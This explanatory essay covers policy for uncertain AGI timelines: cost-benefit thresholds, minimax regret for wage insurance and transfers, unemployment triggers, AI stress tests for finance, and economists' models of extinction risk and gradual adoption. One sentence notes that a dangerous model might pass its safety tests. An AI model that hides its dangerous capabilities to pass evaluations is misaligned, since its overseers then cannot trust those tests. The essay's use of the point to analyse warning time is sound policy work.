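Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early for AGI. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and the failure obvious. If it arrives in 2050, early spending on experts and testing will still have been useful. But rules that come too early can protect large companies from start-ups and discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted. People could also use the fear of catastrophe to defend almost any safety spending.

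The RAND researchers therefore favour measures that help in many futures, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. They want officials to be open about which other policies depend on when AGI arrives. For example, strict safety rules in the next few years make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting for job losses before helping workers makes sense only if it is further off.

Readers should check the report's details, since language models drafted most of it. One chapter reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. The next chapter recommends the same test as an indicator of progress, but says the best models remain well below expert level on it.

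### Acting before the evidence is clear

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would remove 30 percent of a loss of 100. It is worth buying if

chance of the loss × 30 > 1,

which means a chance above 3.3 percent. Two ministers who put the chance at 5 and 50 percent should both vote for it. A disagreement about how well the measure works could matter more. If it would remove only 3 percent of the loss, the chance would have to be above 33 percent. Sarma and colleagues make a related point, that a 20 percent forecast is of little use to officials unless they also know how their choices would change it.

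Waiting can still be the better choice, because the government saves its money if the danger never appears. But if preparation takes three years and clear warning comes only one year ahead, a government that waits for proof is choosing not to be ready in time, even if it doesn't realise this.

If there are no false alarms, waiting gains 29 each time the loss is coming and the warning arrives at least three years before it. The table compares waiting with acting now.

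| Chance of the loss | Average gain from acting now | Average gain from waiting, if warning always comes in time | How often warning must come in time for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.45 | 34% |
| 10% | 2 | 2.9 | 69% |
| 20% | 5 | 5.8 | 86% |

Someone who thinks a loss is likely should therefore wait only if the warning is very reliable. Three years of clear warning seems optimistic for an abrupt AI catastrophe, since a dangerous model might pass its safety tests. That much warning is more plausible for job losses, because payroll records can show a small change before it becomes a large one.

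None of these figures depends on whether the loss would come in 2030 or 2045. The government needs to know how much warning it will get and how long preparation will take. Cutting the preparation time from three years to one could help as much as a better forecast.

### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If it replaced half, Citrini's product manager, whose pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000, would get $67,500 a year. Automatic transfers are payments to people without work that rise by law when unemployment passes a set level. The invented figures below show the total cost to society, including the cost of the programme, in three futures.

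| | Little displacement | Many people take worse jobs | Many people find no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Wage insurance | 2 | 20 | 95 |
| Automatic transfers | 1 | 35 | 60 |

A robust measure does acceptably well in every future, so which measures qualify depends on the cost limit someone chooses. If the government can't accept a cost above 65, only automatic transfers qualify. If it can accept 97, wage insurance qualifies too.

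Another approach is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between the cost of an option and the cost of the best option in the same future. With neither measure, the maximum regret is 40, because the government would pay 100 in the last future when it could have paid 60. The maximum regret is 35 for wage insurance and 15 for automatic transfers, so the government would choose transfers.

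But if the officials had left out the last column, they would choose wage insurance instead, because its worst regret would be only 2. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but whoever lists the futures has a lot of influence over the choice. CFG designed its scenarios for testing policies in this way. Because it didn't vary job losses independently, a labour ministry would have to add its own columns.

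The ministry may also need less agreement about probabilities than it thinks. Wage insurance has a lower average cost than transfers only if the worse-jobs future is more than about 2.3 times as likely as the no-jobs future. Officials can debate that ratio, which is mostly about how AI affects work, without choosing a date for either future. (They could also adopt both measures, which would probably be best if the budget allows it.)

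### Payments and reviews that start on a trigger

A government can also act in stages, building the payment system now and passing a law that starts the payments when an indicator reaches a certain level. Sarma and colleagues think help for workers can wait until job losses are visible, but governments have to start setting up the programs before then. More generous unemployment insurance, training places and benefits that people keep when they change jobs all take years to set up.

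The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger of this kind in 2019. The government would send people money once the three-month average of the unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its low for the previous 12 months. If unemployment rose from 4 percent by a third of a point a month, roughly the pace now required to match Citrini's scenario, payments would start after about three months.

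If unemployment instead rose by 0.4 points a year, they would never start, even though the rate would reach 8 percent after ten years. A second trigger, set at 6 percent unemployment, for example, would catch the slower rise. Neither trigger would help the product manager, who counts as employed when she drives for Uber. Wage insurance needs a trigger based on how much pay people lose when they change jobs.

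Triggers based on AI capability are harder to design. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials reconsider long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically.

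That warning is in some tension with their advice to set explicit triggers, but a government can follow both. It can pay unemployed people automatically, because the right response to high unemployment is fairly clear. The right response to a test score is much less clear, so a trigger based on a score could instead require a named official to publish a review within 30 days. In a very fast takeoff, even 30 days might be too long.

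### AI scenarios in financial stress tests

Financial supervisors already use scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In a stress test, they assume a crisis and calculate whether banks have enough capital to survive it. The US Federal Reserve's 2025 test assumed a crisis not caused by AI, in which unemployment reached 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. Citrini's scenario has about the same unemployment but a much smaller fall in house prices.

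The cause of a crisis could still change who defaults. Citrini's crisis begins with well-paid office workers and loans to software companies. Investment funds and insurers, rather than banks, hold many of these loans. A supervisor could test this scenario by assuming that office workers lose their jobs at three times the usual recession rate and that every software loan falls to 58 cents on the dollar, as Zendesk's does in the story.

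In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons criticised the financial authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI. It urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests that assume an AI-driven shock to the markets. Such a test could be useful even if nobody can predict when the shock will come. An insurer with too little capital to survive the shock needs more whether the shock comes in 2028 or 2035, though supervisors would have to repeat the test as the insurer's investments change.

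### How much risk is faster growth worth?

An insurer that survives a crash can rebuild its capital, but nobody can recover from extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. People should keep using it as long as

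value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk.

The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 in the US, where Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The left side rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to buying more things.

How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is only 5, so people should never start.

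Jones says he made up the annual risks. His second model doesn't need them because it treats AI as a single gamble and calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption immediately | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate makes such a difference because longer lives and extinction both affect how many years people live, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra goods do. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

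In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. If γ is 3 and AI only raises growth, the superforecasters should go ahead with AI but the experts should not. If AI also halves the death rate, even someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should go ahead. People who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about what to do because they disagree about how much AI will reduce the death rate.

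The date matters much less. Suppose γ is 2 and the US economy grows by 2 percent a year for another ten years before anyone has to decide. The largest risk worth accepting in exchange for unlimited consumption would then fall from 7.1 to about 5.9 percent under Jones's formula, because people would have slightly more to lose.

However, the model only compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance that AI causes extinction is 10 percent if we use it now and 5 percent if we wait ten years, and that AI would halve an ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year. An average person's chance of surviving both the decade and the extinction risk is about 86 percent either way. Higher incomes are then a reason to go ahead now, and concern for future generations is a reason to wait.

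Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Gradual adoption when the harm is uncertain

Many possible harms from AI would stop short of extinction and affect some industries more than others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back to the old technology.

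In the main example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without a disaster lowers their estimate, to about 13 percent after ten years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where it could do the least damage, then expand to the others as confidence grows.

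In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if an old technology improves by 2 percent a year and a new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60, because they assume that a technology's potential damage grows with its power. The first industries should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but the riskiest industries should wait longer. If the potential damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

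The example doesn't show that AI needs a 40-year delay. Part of the delay arises because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so industries initially lose nothing by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that if people can learn only from use, a few early trials would be better than a general delay.

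Years without a catastrophe are also no reassurance about a risk that begins only when AI reaches some high level of ability. To guard against such a risk, a government would need to slow AI development near that level, whatever the year.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for regulation depends less on the numbers. A company adopts AI too early if other people bear much of the damage, as when a social media platform profits from disinformation. A single tax on AI would delay every company, but those that do the most harm to others might still adopt first. The economists therefore suggest higher taxes in riskier industries or, if that is impractical, a temporary ban in the riskiest ones.

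### Can a tiny chance of a vast loss justify anything?

If a 3.3 percent chance of losing 100 justifies the measure, so does a one-in-3-billion chance of losing 10 billion. Nobody can estimate such a small chance, so anyone could demand the money by imagining a large enough disaster.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, treats a similar difficulty as a real feature of catastrophic risk. Nobody has seen the worst outcomes, so past data can't show how rare they are. He guessed that the Earth had about a 5 percent chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and about a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His "dismal theorem" shows that the expected loss can be infinite under this kind of uncertainty. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

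| Size of loss | Chance, if each step is 20 times rarer | Adds to expected loss | Chance, if each step is 5 times rarer | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 2% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.025% | 2.5 | 0.4% | 40 |
| All steps, without end | | 20 in total | | No limit |

Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if the chance of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Some fat-tailed distributions, but not all, give an infinite expected loss. To get a finite answer in those cases, he puts a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and the policy then depends heavily on that value.

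Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails aren't enough. The harm must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probability. In his simplified version, the chance of consumption close to a very low level c is proportional to c^k, and α measures aversion to risk in the same way as Jones's γ. The expected loss is finite if

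α < k + 2.

With α at 2, it is finite for every positive k. With α at 3, it is finite only if k is above 1.

Nordhaus also thinks the assumption of unlimited harm leads to absurd choices. It would require people to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of it hitting the Earth, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. He would rather treat the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

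His other objection is more useful for policy. Weitzman's theorem describes a loss but no decision that could change it. If nobody could stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do, however terrible, would be no reason to spend more on stopping smaller ones. Similarly, if a measure is supposed to reduce the loss by 30 percent, an official should ask how it would do that and whether it might instead make things worse. Strict rules in one country, for example, could push AI research to a less careful one. If the chances of helping and of doing harm are both around one in 3 billion, nobody can tell which is larger.

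Nordhaus still accepts that extreme events are sometimes very important, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to his particular formulation. They disagree more about whether catastrophes outweigh everything else than about whether to consider them.

Most of the argument about AI doesn't involve such tiny chances. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the measure would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.33 percent, so even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would just justify it. Their estimate could be wrong, but they didn't invent it to win an argument.

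Acting too early can also be expensive. Suppose the measure costs 1 every year instead of 1 in total, and the chance of the loss of 100 is 10 percent. The expected benefit is 3, so the measure is worthwhile only if it is needed for less than three years. The date therefore matters a lot for measures with a high annual cost, such as a halt to AI training, which would also delay new medicines. It matters much less for automatic transfers, which cost little until unemployment rises. Someone who proposes a long halt should say roughly when they expect the danger to arrive, or what research findings would end the halt.
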